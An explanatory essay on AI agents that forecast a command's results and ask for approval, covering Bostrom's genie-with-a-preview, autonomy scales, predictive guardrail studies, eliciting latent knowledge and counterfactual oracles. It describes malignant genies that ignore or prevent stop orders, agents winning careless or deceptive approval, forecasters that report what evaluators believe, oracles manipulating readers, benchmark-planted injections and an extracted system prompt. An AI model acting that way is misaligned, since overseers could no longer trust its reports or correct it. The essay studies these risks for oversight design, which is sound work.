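# AI systems that ask for confirmation before carrying out a command, and the difference between genies and sovereigns

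## The proposal and the kinds of system it applies to

An AI system could forecast the results of a command, show the forecast to a person, and carry out the command only if that person agrees. This check goes further than the "Are you sure?" that many computer programs display before deleting a file, which repeats the command without predicting its consequences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a check for machines far more intelligent than any human in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on the different kinds of machine people might build. The same design problem now comes up on a smaller scale with AI agents, which are programs that browse the web, write code and use other software on someone's behalf.

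### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom sorts advanced AI into four kinds, and he warns in a note that their names are only labels.

An oracle answers questions and does nothing else. His everyday example is the pocket calculator, an oracle for arithmetic. A genie receives a high-level command, carries it out, and then pauses until the next one. Industrial robots come close, as a commenter suggests under *Superintelligence 15*, the notes of an online reading group on the book. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad, possibly very long-range goals. The same commenter offers automated trading systems, which buy and sell all day without anyone ordering the individual trades. The word "sovereign" sounds grander than the definition requires: an AI that held down an office job and had no designs on the world would also count, according to the notes.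 A tool, finally, is a system that its designers did not build to pursue goals. Bostrom's example is Excel, which adds up a column of numbers and has no preference about the sum or about what the user does with it. (He counts the calculator as a tool too, so the kinds overlap at the simple end.)

Bostrom distinguishes oracles, genies and sovereigns by the precautions that suit each. Engineers can box an oracle, which means cutting it off from the world except for a narrow channel. A genie has to act in the world, so its designers must give up most of the boxing, though they may still be able to limit the scope of its goals. Neither method is much use for a sovereign. Bostrom calls the genie a compromise between the oracle and the sovereign, though not necessarily a good one.

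A genie is defined by its pause after carrying out a command, which is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose the command is to make exactly one million paperclips. Bostrom points out in an earlier chapter that a machine that reasons in probabilities will never be entirely certain it has made the right number. If its only goal is to hit that number, it gains a little from each recount and loses nothing, so it never stops. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a genie more strictly, as a system for orders of limited scope, meaning that a bounded amount of effort can finish them and further effort does not make the result count as any better. Bostrom's definition has no such clause, so a badly chosen command could make a genie work without end, much as a sovereign does.

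### Stop buttons, and benign and malignant failure

Bostrom describes the obvious attraction of a genie, the user's ability to call it off, as largely illusory because it holds only for benign failures (p. 149). In those cases, the user can command the genie to stop or to reverse what it has done, whereas a sovereign would continue regardless.

In a benign failure, the machine makes a mistake but still obeys orders. For example, it might misread a command and start on the wrong folder, but stop when its user tells it to. In a malignant failure, it ignores the order to stop. Bostrom's example is a genie for which carrying out the existing command has become a final goal, something it seeks for its own sake. The genie disregards an order to stop because stopping would interfere with that goal. Bostrom adds in a note that even a genie incapable of disobeying a new command could act to prevent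 anyone from issuing one.

Thirty pages earlier, Bostrom had used "benign" and "malignant" somewhat differently. In that passage, a malignant failure is one that involves an existential catastrophe, the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. It can happen at most once, and only to a project that has already succeeded at a great deal, since a weak machine could not do so much harm. A project that runs out of money fails benignly. The two senses more or less coincide for a superintelligence that can overpower everyone, but they differ for weaker systems. An office agent that keeps deleting files after its user has told it to stop has failed malignantly in the sense of page 149, even though someone can still shut it down. "Malignant" has the page 149 sense from here on, because that sense is the relevant one for confirmation.

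Another, simpler weakness of stop buttons is that an order to stop can come too late, even when the machine obeys it at once. If an agent has already erased the only copy of a database, stopping it won't bring the database back. A check before the action can prevent this loss, which is probably the best reason to want one.

### The genie with a preview

After discussing the stop button, Bostrom briefly proposes that builders could try to make a "genie-with-a-preview", which would automatically predict the salient results of a command, show the user the prediction, and ask for confirmation before proceeding. He adds that if builders could do this for a genie, they could also do it for a sovereign, so the preview does not clearly distinguish the two kinds. His table at the end of the chapter lists the preview for both. For genies, it also lists staged execution, in which the machine makes its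 change in parts and people review each part. For sovereigns, it also lists "sponsor ratification", a review by the people behind the project.

The discussion below the Arbital entry describes nearly the same design under the name "online genie". The genie describes its plans and their probable consequences, people check them, the genie acts, and people review the results before making the next request.

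A person who asks an oracle for a plan reads the plan before carrying it out, so review is built in. Bostrom doubts that having a genie carry out the plan itself would save enough time to justify giving up the oracle's confinement to a box. A genie-with-a-preview restores the chance to review the plan, but not the confinement.

In a note on oracles, Bostrom grants that a user might notice when a plan satisfies the stated criterion but misses the point of the request. He writes that the chance of this depends on how understandable the output is and how charitably the machine chooses which features to bring to the user's attention. The reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 15* add that a short summary has to cover a large and complicated future, and that if the machine understands human values fairly well, whatever spoils that future will probably be a subtle detail. The machine will point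 out the detail only if it already predicts that the user might object, so a machine that is wrong about the user's values and does not know where it is wrong will leave the detail out.

On this argument, a preview helps only when the machine has identified some feature of the outcome but is uncertain how the user would feel about it. Such cases may be rare for a superintelligence about to remake the world, but they are surely more common with ordinary commands. An agent can easily list the folders it plans to delete without having any information that an auditor will want one of them, while the person reading the list may know this immediately.

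### Five steps from command to action

Bostrom's two sentences leave the machinery to the builder, who has to get five things right:

1. Forecast. The system works out a plan for the command and predicts its results.
2. Decide whether to ask. A rule or calculation, the trigger, determines whether an action needs approval.
3. Show. The system presents a preview, which contains its reading of the command, its plan and the results it expects.
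4. Get a decision. The approver, a person or group whose yes the system needs, agrees, refuses or demands changes.
5. Wait and execute. A mechanism called the gate stops the action from running until the yes arrives, and then lets through only what the approver agreed to.

Bostrom's genie asks for confirmation of every command, so it hardly needs a rule for when to ask. Users can tolerate this if the commands are few and important. An agent that takes thousands of small actions a day has to choose which ones are worth a person's time to review. According to Arbital, a genie can ask its user questions before and during a task, provided it recognises when a situation is ambiguous.

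Suppose a company spends $40,000 a month on cloud storage, and an employee tells an agent to "cut our storage bill by 30%". The agent surveys the files and drafts a plan to move closed projects to a slower, cheaper archive, which saves 20% of the bill, and delete server logs more than a year old, which saves another 11%. It forecasts a new bill of $27,600 and a wait of up to twelve hours for anyone who needs an archived file. Under its trigger, the move may go ahead because it is easy to reverse, but the agent has to ask before deleting the logs because deletion is permanent. Its preview states that it took "storage bill" to mean only the cloud bill, and lists the logs by department, with the saving from each. The approver, who is the head of IT, sees the finance department's logs on the list and remembers that the auditors require seven years of them. She refuses that part, which accounts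 for 4% of the bill, and approves the rest, so the total saving falls to 27%. The gate blocks every deletion until she answers, then lets the agent delete only the logs she approved.

Any one of these steps could fail while the rest worked. The forecast might miss a program that reads the old logs every night. A crude trigger might class deletion as routine housekeeping, so nobody would see the preview. If the preview gave only a total, it would not show that the finance logs were included. Even with a good list, the head of IT might approve the plan in a hurry. She would then have given a false approval, which is approval of a plan she would have refused had she understood its results. The gate would let that plan through just as if she had understood it. The agent might also be able to bypass the gate if it has another route to the files.

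A sovereign would follow the same steps, but it would start from a standing mandate to keep the company's costs down instead of a command. It would come up with the storage plan itself, and it would have to explain in its preview why it proposed to do anything to the files.

### Levels of automation and autonomy

Engineers studied how to divide work between people and computers long before anyone described AI systems as genies. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance while a computer does part of the work. Its scale of automation has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. Levels five and six look almost alike. At level five the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves, while at level six it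 carries the action out unless the human vetoes it in time.

An approval rule and a veto rule have different results when nobody answers. If the head of IT is on a long flight, an approval rule keeps the agent from deleting the logs, and the bill stays high for another day. Under a veto rule, the agent deletes them, including the finance logs, even though nobody has reviewed the deletion.

Bostrom's preview belongs at level five because it requires the human's approval. A veto works more like a stop button with some advance notice, since the human still has to notice the problem and get an order through before time runs out. It therefore shares the weakness in Bostrom's note about the genie that prevents new commands. Such a machine could defeat a veto by keeping the human from answering. Under an approval rule, it could not proceed without an answer, so it would have to obtain a yes by deception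 or bypass the approval step. This seems a good reason to require approval for irreversible actions.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a five-level scale for agents built on large language models, naming each level after the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy.

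| Level | User's role | When the agent involves the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can edit the plan or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but submits its plan for review and asks for preferences along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks when it is stuck, when it needs credentials, or before a consequential action |
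| 5 | Observer | Never; the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

An agent that works through a task alone but stops for permission before it spends money or deletes data is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. They give the example of an agent asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The user can specify beforehand which actions need approval. The agent displays its plan but does not wait for comments. It picks its own sources and datasets, and asks the user for a login, the key to an analysis tool, and approval of the report's format. They put Microsoft Copilot at level 1 and OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator at level 2. A developer can move a product up or down the scale by changing when it has to ask.

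Bostrom's genie-with-a-preview does not fit into a single level of the scale, because it seeks agreement to the whole plan before it starts, as a level 3 agent does, and then works alone, as a level 4 agent does. The level 4 "approver" may see much less than Bostrom had in mind. In the storage example, she might get only a request to delete some logs, without seeing the larger plan.

An agent's level is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues compare a level-5 agent that can earn money unaided with a level-4 agent that can do so after a single approval, and they judge the risks similar. They propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation", in which evaluators run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add user involvement round by round until it passes. This measures how much help the agent needs to finish the job, but not whether the person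 who approved its actions understood them.

Feng and colleagues leave several questions open at level 4, including how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential and how to keep users from approving requests without reading them. They also ask how to detect a misaligned agent (one whose objective conflicts with its user's) that gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Such an agent doesn't need to defy the user, as Bostrom's malignant genie defies the stop button, because it can get the user's careless approval instead.

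## Forecasting what a command will lead to

Before the storage agent asks the head of IT whether it may delete the old server logs, it has to work out what the deletion would do. The files don't show that a billing program reads the old logs every night, or that the auditors need the finance logs. Whether the forecast includes these facts depends largely on how the agent makes the forecast.

### Four forecasts of one deletion

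The easiest method is a dry run. The agent runs the deletion command with its last step switched off, so the command only lists the files it would delete. The list is usually exact, because the same code picks the files in the real run, and it would make a mistyped folder name obvious. But it contains nothing about the billing program or the auditors, and it can go out of date if someone adds files before the real run. Some tools have no dry run, and a dry run of an email to a supplier can't show how the supplier would react.

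A sandbox is an isolated copy of the system where the agent can carry out the deletion. If the copy includes the billing program and the agent leaves the copy running overnight, the program fails and the agent can include the failure in its forecast. A sandbox doesn't show effects on anything outside the copy, such as the auditors. Copying a large archive also uses storage, which the company was trying to save.

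A learned model of the environment is a program trained on records of what happened after earlier actions. Given the current state and a proposed action, it predicts the next state. A model trained on this company's records might link log deletions to billing errors the next morning, even if nobody had written the connection down. If nobody there has deleted old logs before, the model has no records of it to learn from.

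Finally, the agent can ask a language model to predict the results, using general knowledge that the other methods lack. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same example, in which an agent cleans up some logs and makes a later audit impossible. A language model could identify this danger without any records from the company. But it would have no information about this company's billing program unless someone supplied it, and it might describe a result that never happens as fluently as one that does.

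An agent should probably combine these methods, since they miss different things. In this example, the agent gets the list of files from the dry run, learns about the billing program from the sandbox, and gets the idea of checking with the auditors from the language model.

### Looking ahead to finish a task

Researchers use the term "world model" for a program that predicts the results of actions. A general language model with suitable instructions can be one. Researchers first gave world models to web agents to help the agents finish tasks. WebDreamer, an early system, used a language model to predict where candidate actions on a website would lead, and filtered out the unpromising ones.

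*R-WoM* (2025) extends the look-ahead to several steps. The world model simulates a short future for each action the agent is considering, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) is closer to Bostrom's preview because its agent drafts a whole plan before running any of it. The agent proposes a call to a software tool, gets a simulated reply from the world model, and revises the plan until it looks workable. A person could read the resulting record of calls and predicted replies, although MCP-Cosmos selects the final plan automatically.

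Looking further ahead quickly takes much more computation. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, describes shallow look-ahead as needing little computation but being short-sighted, and notes that deep search explores exponentially more futures. With five possible actions at every step, an agent has 125 futures to consider after three steps and 15,625 after six.

The extra computation spent on forecasting does not always help. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), a world model predicts the screen that would follow each candidate action, the agent uses the predicted screen to choose its next action, and a judge model compares the resulting futures. Agents that had a tutorial for the task gained little from this, perhaps because a tutorial already explains where each click leads. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for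 Foresight* (2026) let agents choose at each step whether to simulate an action or carry it out. It found that agents may rarely simulate or misread the predictions, and that forcing them to simulate brought no consistent gain.

### Looking ahead to prevent harm

A world model can also check an action the agent has proposed. Chen and colleagues built SafePred to do this for agents that operate a computer. They had watched such an agent set up a programming project that needed a different version of Python. Instead of creating a separate environment, the agent changed the version the whole operating system used. The project ran, but the change broke the package manager and other services that depended on the old version. Repairing such damage can mean reinstalling the system. A guardrail that checks only whether an action looks safe at the moment would probably have allowed the change.

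SafePred gives a language model the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a list of safety policies. The model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, including whether the action creates an irreversible obstacle. It then lists the policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If every candidate action scores above a threshold, the agent gets an explanation of the risks, revises its plan and tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

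Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks, OS-Harm and WASP. On WASP, which plants malicious instructions in GitHub and Reddit pages, they also report that task performance was 21.4% better than with guardrails that lack prediction. But they class every attack in WASP as a short-term risk, so that improvement is not evidence that SafePred can foresee delayed harm like the Python failure.

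*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts of such a guardrail separately. It compared agents without a forecast, agents that could ask for a forecast but were free to ignore it, and agents behind a gate that blocked any action with a bad forecast. One benchmark, HarnessAudit, sets digital office tasks with rules about which tools, files and information an agent may use. The table gives each agent's safety and task-completion scores on these tasks, in that order, out of 100.

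| Agent | No forecast | Optional forecast | Forecast with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The gate raised the safety scores of all four agents by 2.7 to 10.1 points, though GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work. The optional forecast did little, and made two agents less safe. Agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but they corrected unsafe actions at most 20% of the time.

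The results were worse on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. With the gate, Gemini finished the task and passed the safety checks in 33% of runs, up from 20%. The other three agents did slightly or considerably worse than without a forecast. The gate also multiplied the number of tokens used (the units of text that language models process) by 6.3 on the office tasks and by about 3.2 on the household tasks.

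Zhao and colleagues then tested seven models as forecasters on recorded runs. They asked each model whether the current action or a later one, up to five actions ahead, would break a rule. After the first action, recall (the share of risky actions that the model flagged) fell, while overall accuracy often stayed about the same. This can happen because most actions are safe. If 10 actions in 100 are risky and a model flags only two of them, with no false alarms, it is 92% accurate even though it misses eight risky actions.

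This test is somewhat harder than forecasting what a plan submitted for approval will lead to. The models had to guess both what the agent would do later and whether it would be risky, whereas a preview can start from a fixed list of steps. Recall might fall less with such a list.

### Whether the content of the forecast matters

Zhao and colleagues also altered the forecasts given to Qwen behind the gate. Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score by a further 3.5 points but lowered completion by 10.5. The gate still received the original verdict on each action, so it could still block risky ones, but the agent no longer learned what to change. This suggests that most of the protection came from blocking and the explanation mainly helped the agent find an acceptable alternative.

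Reversing the verdicts as well raised the safety score to 90.1 but cut completion to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score means little without the completion score.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox. Qwen then scored 84.7 for safety and 78.3 for completion, no better than with the language model's predictions. Each trial covered only one action, and they found that an action could pass while later actions still led to violations. The log deletion might also pass such a trial, since nothing breaks until the billing program runs that night.

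In one run, the agent treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it could publish a document, and went ahead without checking further. These experiments had no human approver, but a person could easily treat a reassuring preview the same way.

### How errors build up over a long plan

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, the agent forecasts each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole forecast is right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In general, for n steps with accuracy p per step, the chance is p^n.

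| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

To be 90% sure of a completely correct 20-step forecast, the agent would need about 99.5% accuracy at each step.

Real errors are seldom independent. If the agent misreads a setting that affects every step, it will tend to make many errors in the same forecast. When errors cluster this way, more than 36% of forecasts are completely correct, but the rest contain more mistakes. At the extreme, 95% of forecasts are right at every step and 5% are wrong at every step.

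Errors can also lead to further errors. A model that forecasts step by step bases each prediction on the previous predicted state, so after a mistake at step three, it predicts step four from a situation that will never exist. If 95% is the accuracy of a step when every earlier step was right, these further errors don't change the 36%, which counts only forecasts with no mistakes, but they make the other 64% less accurate. To avoid compounding errors, SafePred describes the long-term effects directly from the current state instead of simulating the steps in between.

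Zhao and colleagues compared these two ways of forecasting and found that neither was consistently better. With the full safety rules and a horizon of six actions, Qwen was more accurate overall when it simulated each step, but it caught more of the risky actions when it predicted the outcome directly.

"Completely right" is also a very strict standard. A forecast that gets one file's size wrong fails it, though the approver would hardly care. She needs the forecast to be right about the few results that would change her decision.

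Staged execution shortens the horizon of each forecast. If the agent divides the 20 steps into four stages of five, each stage has a 77% chance of a correct forecast. The chance that all four are correct is still 36%, so staging does not make an error less likely overall. But the agent starts each new forecast from the state it has actually reached, and the approver can compare the last forecast with what happened. If the comparison reveals an error, the agent has carried out at most five steps on a wrong forecast.

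The storage agent could delete one department's logs and wait a night, which would reveal the problem with the billing program before the other logs were gone. Deleting in stages would not save the finance logs if they were deleted first, because the auditors might not ask for them until the following year. Staging works best when the early stages are reversible and their effects appear quickly. For example, the agent could make the logs inaccessible for a month before deleting them, though this would give up a month's savings.

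### Accurate forecasts and honest ones

A forecast is accurate if it matches what happens, and honest if it matches what the system itself predicts. An honest system can be wrong because it lacks information, and a very capable one can predict correctly but report something else.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this second danger in a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. They called the problem Eliciting Latent Knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. They worried that a system trained on human judgments might learn to report what a person would conclude from the available evidence, even when the system had better information.

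Suppose the head of IT grades the agent's forecasts using a storage dashboard that shows a green light whenever a department's archive folder exists, even if the folder is empty. The agent's internal model correctly represents that a planned deletion will empty the finance archive. If the agent forecasts an empty archive, she sees the green light and marks the forecast wrong, whereas she would mark a forecast of an intact archive right. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the original terms for the two kinds of forecaster this grading could produce. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence.

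Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. They define an honest answer as the most probable value given the system's own beliefs, and show that a sufficiently capable system with enough information is honest exactly when its answers are true. They also prove two results about why simply rewarding true answers can fail.

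If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, any system that performs optimally under that training reports what the evaluator believes. The misleading dashboard is an example. But suppose the archive was full every time she checked it during training, so the green light was always correct. The direct translator and the human simulator would then have given the same answers and earned the same marks, and their answers might first differ on the day the archive is empty. Friedl and colleagues prove that training that does not favor one equally capable system over another may produce either one, provided the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training.

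The second theorem shows that this kind of training cannot guarantee an honest system, but does not rule one out. It covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour, so researchers could instead try to read the answer from inside the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites work by Collin Burns and colleagues, who, without using labelled answers, found patterns in a language model's internal activity that track whether statements are true. This is encouraging, but a pattern that tracks the truth on questions people can check might track popular opinion on questions they can't.

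Another approach is to change the training data. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), a second model reviews a language model's answers, knowing which ones came from a prompt designed to bias them. A reviewer who saw only the answers would not know this, so a model cannot match the training data just by imitating one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, then prompts it in use to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. Both methods seem worth testing on forecasts. But the second works only if the model extends the pattern to an evaluator better than any in its training, and the theorem suggests that behaviour during training cannot establish that it will.

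### A predictor separate from the planner

If the same system writes a plan and forecasts its results, any pressure on it to get plans approved also affects its forecasts. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed separating the two jobs in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their design, Scientist AI, is a predictor that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. It can serve as a guardrail for a separate agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and rejecting the action if that chance is too high. They require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, since a stronger agent might find ways around it.

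Scientist AI's predictor is also meant to average over competing explanations, giving more weight to those that are simpler and fit the data better. A conventionally trained network might instead settle on one explanation and forecast with great confidence. Suppose two explanations fit the storage records equally well, one in which the billing program needs the old logs and another in which it reads only recent ones. Scientist AI would report roughly an even chance of a billing failure, and the approver would learn that someone ought to check the program before deleting anything.

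*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the patch's likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. The surrounding software then compares these estimates with preset safety limits before letting the agent continue.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue for trusting such a predictor. They would rewrite most training text as a record of who said what. If an engineer's note reads "billing never uses the old logs", the data would record only that the engineer wrote this, and the predictor would estimate separately whether it is true. A user could then ask about the fact itself instead of what a person would say about it, which responds directly to the worry about human simulators. They also rule out any training signal based on what happens after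 people use a prediction, so training never rewards a forecast for getting a plan approved.

They support this with a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with about the same training error. C measures how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, but they do not measure them. They list requirements for rewriting the training data but do not give a finished algorithm.

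Bengio and colleagues' argument that R is small depends on the kind of harm they consider, which takes many coordinated underestimates of danger and is unlikely to result from a single mistake. An office agent often has less room for error, since one wrong forecast could be enough to lose the finance logs. Bengio and colleagues also explicitly exclude honest errors caused by a lack of data or computing power.

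Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of latent knowledge, because the predictor could hold information that it cannot express in words. Friedl and colleagues, who include Francis Rhys Ward, an author of both papers, write that their results apply to Scientist AI too. Bengio and colleagues reply that they do not need a full solution, since a predictor hiding something dangerous would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors.

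The experiments by Zhao and colleagues include a rough test of separation alone, using ordinary language models as predictors. They kept Qwen as the agent and had a different model make the forecasts. The gate raised Qwen's safety score from 78.8 to 81.5 with Gemini as forecaster, and from 77.4 to 81.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The gain was larger when Qwen forecast for itself, from 76.8 to 85.1. These differences need some caution because Qwen's score without any forecast varied by two points between the comparisons, but they provide no evidence that handing the forecast to another model improves safety by itself. The results also provide little evidence about deliberate deception, which the benchmark was not designed to provoke.

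### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Even an honest forecast can become wrong because someone reads it. Suppose the storage agent predicts that moving closed projects to the slow archive will save 20% of the bill. Employees hear about the twelve-hour wait and first copy the files they might need to fast storage, so the saving is smaller. A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts, as when a prediction of rising profits attracts investors. A system rewarded for accuracy might therefore learn to choose forecasts for their effects on readers.

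Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" to remove this incentive. Most of the time, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits to see what happens, compares the result with the forecast, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Its reward is

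R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays unread and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's forecast, and S is a score for accuracy. With a suitable score, such as minus the squared error, the oracle does best by giving the value it expects if nobody reads the answer. Influencing readers earns it nothing, because it gets no reward when it has readers.

They tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, with a small neural network as the oracle. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The oracle learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts went unread, but its error never fell to zero when people read them. For the same company, a forecast of 10.5 would have come true if people read it, since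 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5, but the oracle was not trained to give it.

This design is hard to apply to commands. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, an unread answer can be scored only if someone tries the treatment. Similarly, to score a forecast about deleting the logs, the company would have to delete them without anyone having read the forecast. It could limit such trials to harmless commands or a sandbox, but it would then have to trust that a forecaster trained on those cases stays honest about dangerous ones, which is the problem of latent knowledge again.

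Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. A yes or no leaves little room for manipulation, but it gives an approver far too little information to judge a plan. Because people read the oracle's answers, it suits questions whose best answer stays the same after they have read it.

Bengio and colleagues handle the problem by having their predictor forecast what would happen if people saw a given forecast. The surrounding software can then look for a forecast that would remain correct after its release. Sometimes there are several. For example, a bank's customers may leave their money alone if they see a forecast of no run, but a forecast of a run could start one. Bengio and colleagues would have the software choose between such forecasts by explicit rules that people can audit. The choice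 affects what happens as well as what the approver reads, so she would have good reason to ask which rule the software used.

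## Deciding when to ask

Once the storage agent has forecast what a deletion would do, it has to decide whether to interrupt the head of IT for confirmation. Its builders can set fixed rules, such as requiring it to ask before it deletes anything, contacts anyone outside the company or spends more than $500. Alternatively, the agent can calculate for each action whether the expected benefit of asking outweighs the drawbacks. Fixed rules are easier to write and check. Calculating case by case can account for details that no rule mentions, but it relies on the agent's own estimates.

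### Fixed rules

OpenAI chose fixed rules for Operator. The *Operator System Card* (2025), its safety report, explains that staff sorted tasks and actions by their potential harm and how easily it could be reversed. Buying shoes, for example, involves searching, going to the checkout and paying. The policy requires a safeguard at the purchase because the wrong pair would annoy the user. The policy also covers sending emails and deleting calendar events. On some websites, such as email services, Operator pauses whenever the user stops watching. OpenAI barred Operator from some tasks altogether, including trading stocks.

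Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes a copy of Operator's instructions that Johann Rehberger obtained. Under these instructions, the agent should ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding items to a cart. The user therefore gets one question per purchase, just before the step that is hard to undo, instead of one per click.

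Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a more general scheme. The software first checks an action against a list of forbidden actions, then against a list of low-risk actions that can run without approval. It sends anything else to a person, including actions that nobody thought to list. Huang and Zhou classify actions by reversibility and by the damage they could do. They warn that too many requests lead people to click "approve" by reflex, while too few allow irreversible damage. Their example is the coding agent Claude Code, whose five permission settings range from asking about everything dangerous to never asking.

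The storage agent's trigger fits this scheme if moving closed projects to the archive is on the low-risk list and deleting logs is on neither list.

Fixed rules depend on the type of action and mostly ignore the circumstances. A rule about deletion requires confirmation for a duplicate temporary file just as it does for seven years of finance logs. A low-risk action can also do harm at the wrong moment. Moving a project to the archive is reversible, but if the sales team needs one of its files for a bid due this afternoon, a twelve-hour wait to retrieve it could lose the contract.

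Small actions can also add up. Under a $500 limit per purchase, an agent could make twenty purchases of $400 and spend $8,000 without asking anyone. A limit on the running total would prevent this. Huang and Zhou recommend such budget caps, along with sandboxes and restricted network access, for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together.

### What asking is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models whether a robot would let a person switch it off, and this model is the usual starting point for calculating when to ask. A robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain how good or bad the action would be for her.

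Let U be the value of the action to the person, with doing nothing worth 0. A robot that doesn't ask should act if the expected value, E[U], is positive and otherwise do nothing, so its best choice is worth max(E[U], 0). A perfect approver allows the action only when U is positive, so asking her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The difference is

gain from asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose deleting a set of old logs would save the company $10,000 if nobody needs them, but cost it $30,000 if somebody does. In thousands of dollars, U is either +10 or −30. The agent estimates an 80% chance that nobody needs them. Acting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the approver stops the deletion in the bad case. Asking is therefore worth $6,000 more than acting.

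Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses anything by asking a perfect approver, and gains something whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, how the gain changes with the agent's estimate.

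| Chance that somebody needs the logs | Acting | Doing nothing | Asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 8 | 0 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | −10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | −26 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gain from asking is largest at 25%, where acting and doing nothing are equally good. Above that, an agent that couldn't ask would leave the logs alone, and asking helps because the approver may say the deletion is fine.

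The model leaves out the cost of asking, but a real request takes up someone's time and delays the work. If this costs $300, the agent should ask when the chance that somebody needs the logs is between 1% and 97%. Below 1% it should delete them without asking, and above 97% it should keep them without asking. If a mistake would cost $300,000 instead of $30,000, the lower limit falls to 0.1%. Calculating when to ask can therefore lead to much the same policy as a rule about irreversible actions, because irreversible mistakes usually cost more.

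### Approvers who make mistakes

The formula changes if the approver can be wrong. Suppose she rejects a share a of good plans and passes a share b of bad ones, and that asking costs c. In the example with a 20% risk, asking is worth

8(1 − a) − 6b − c

Acting without asking is worth 2, so asking is better only if 8a + 6b + c is less than 6.

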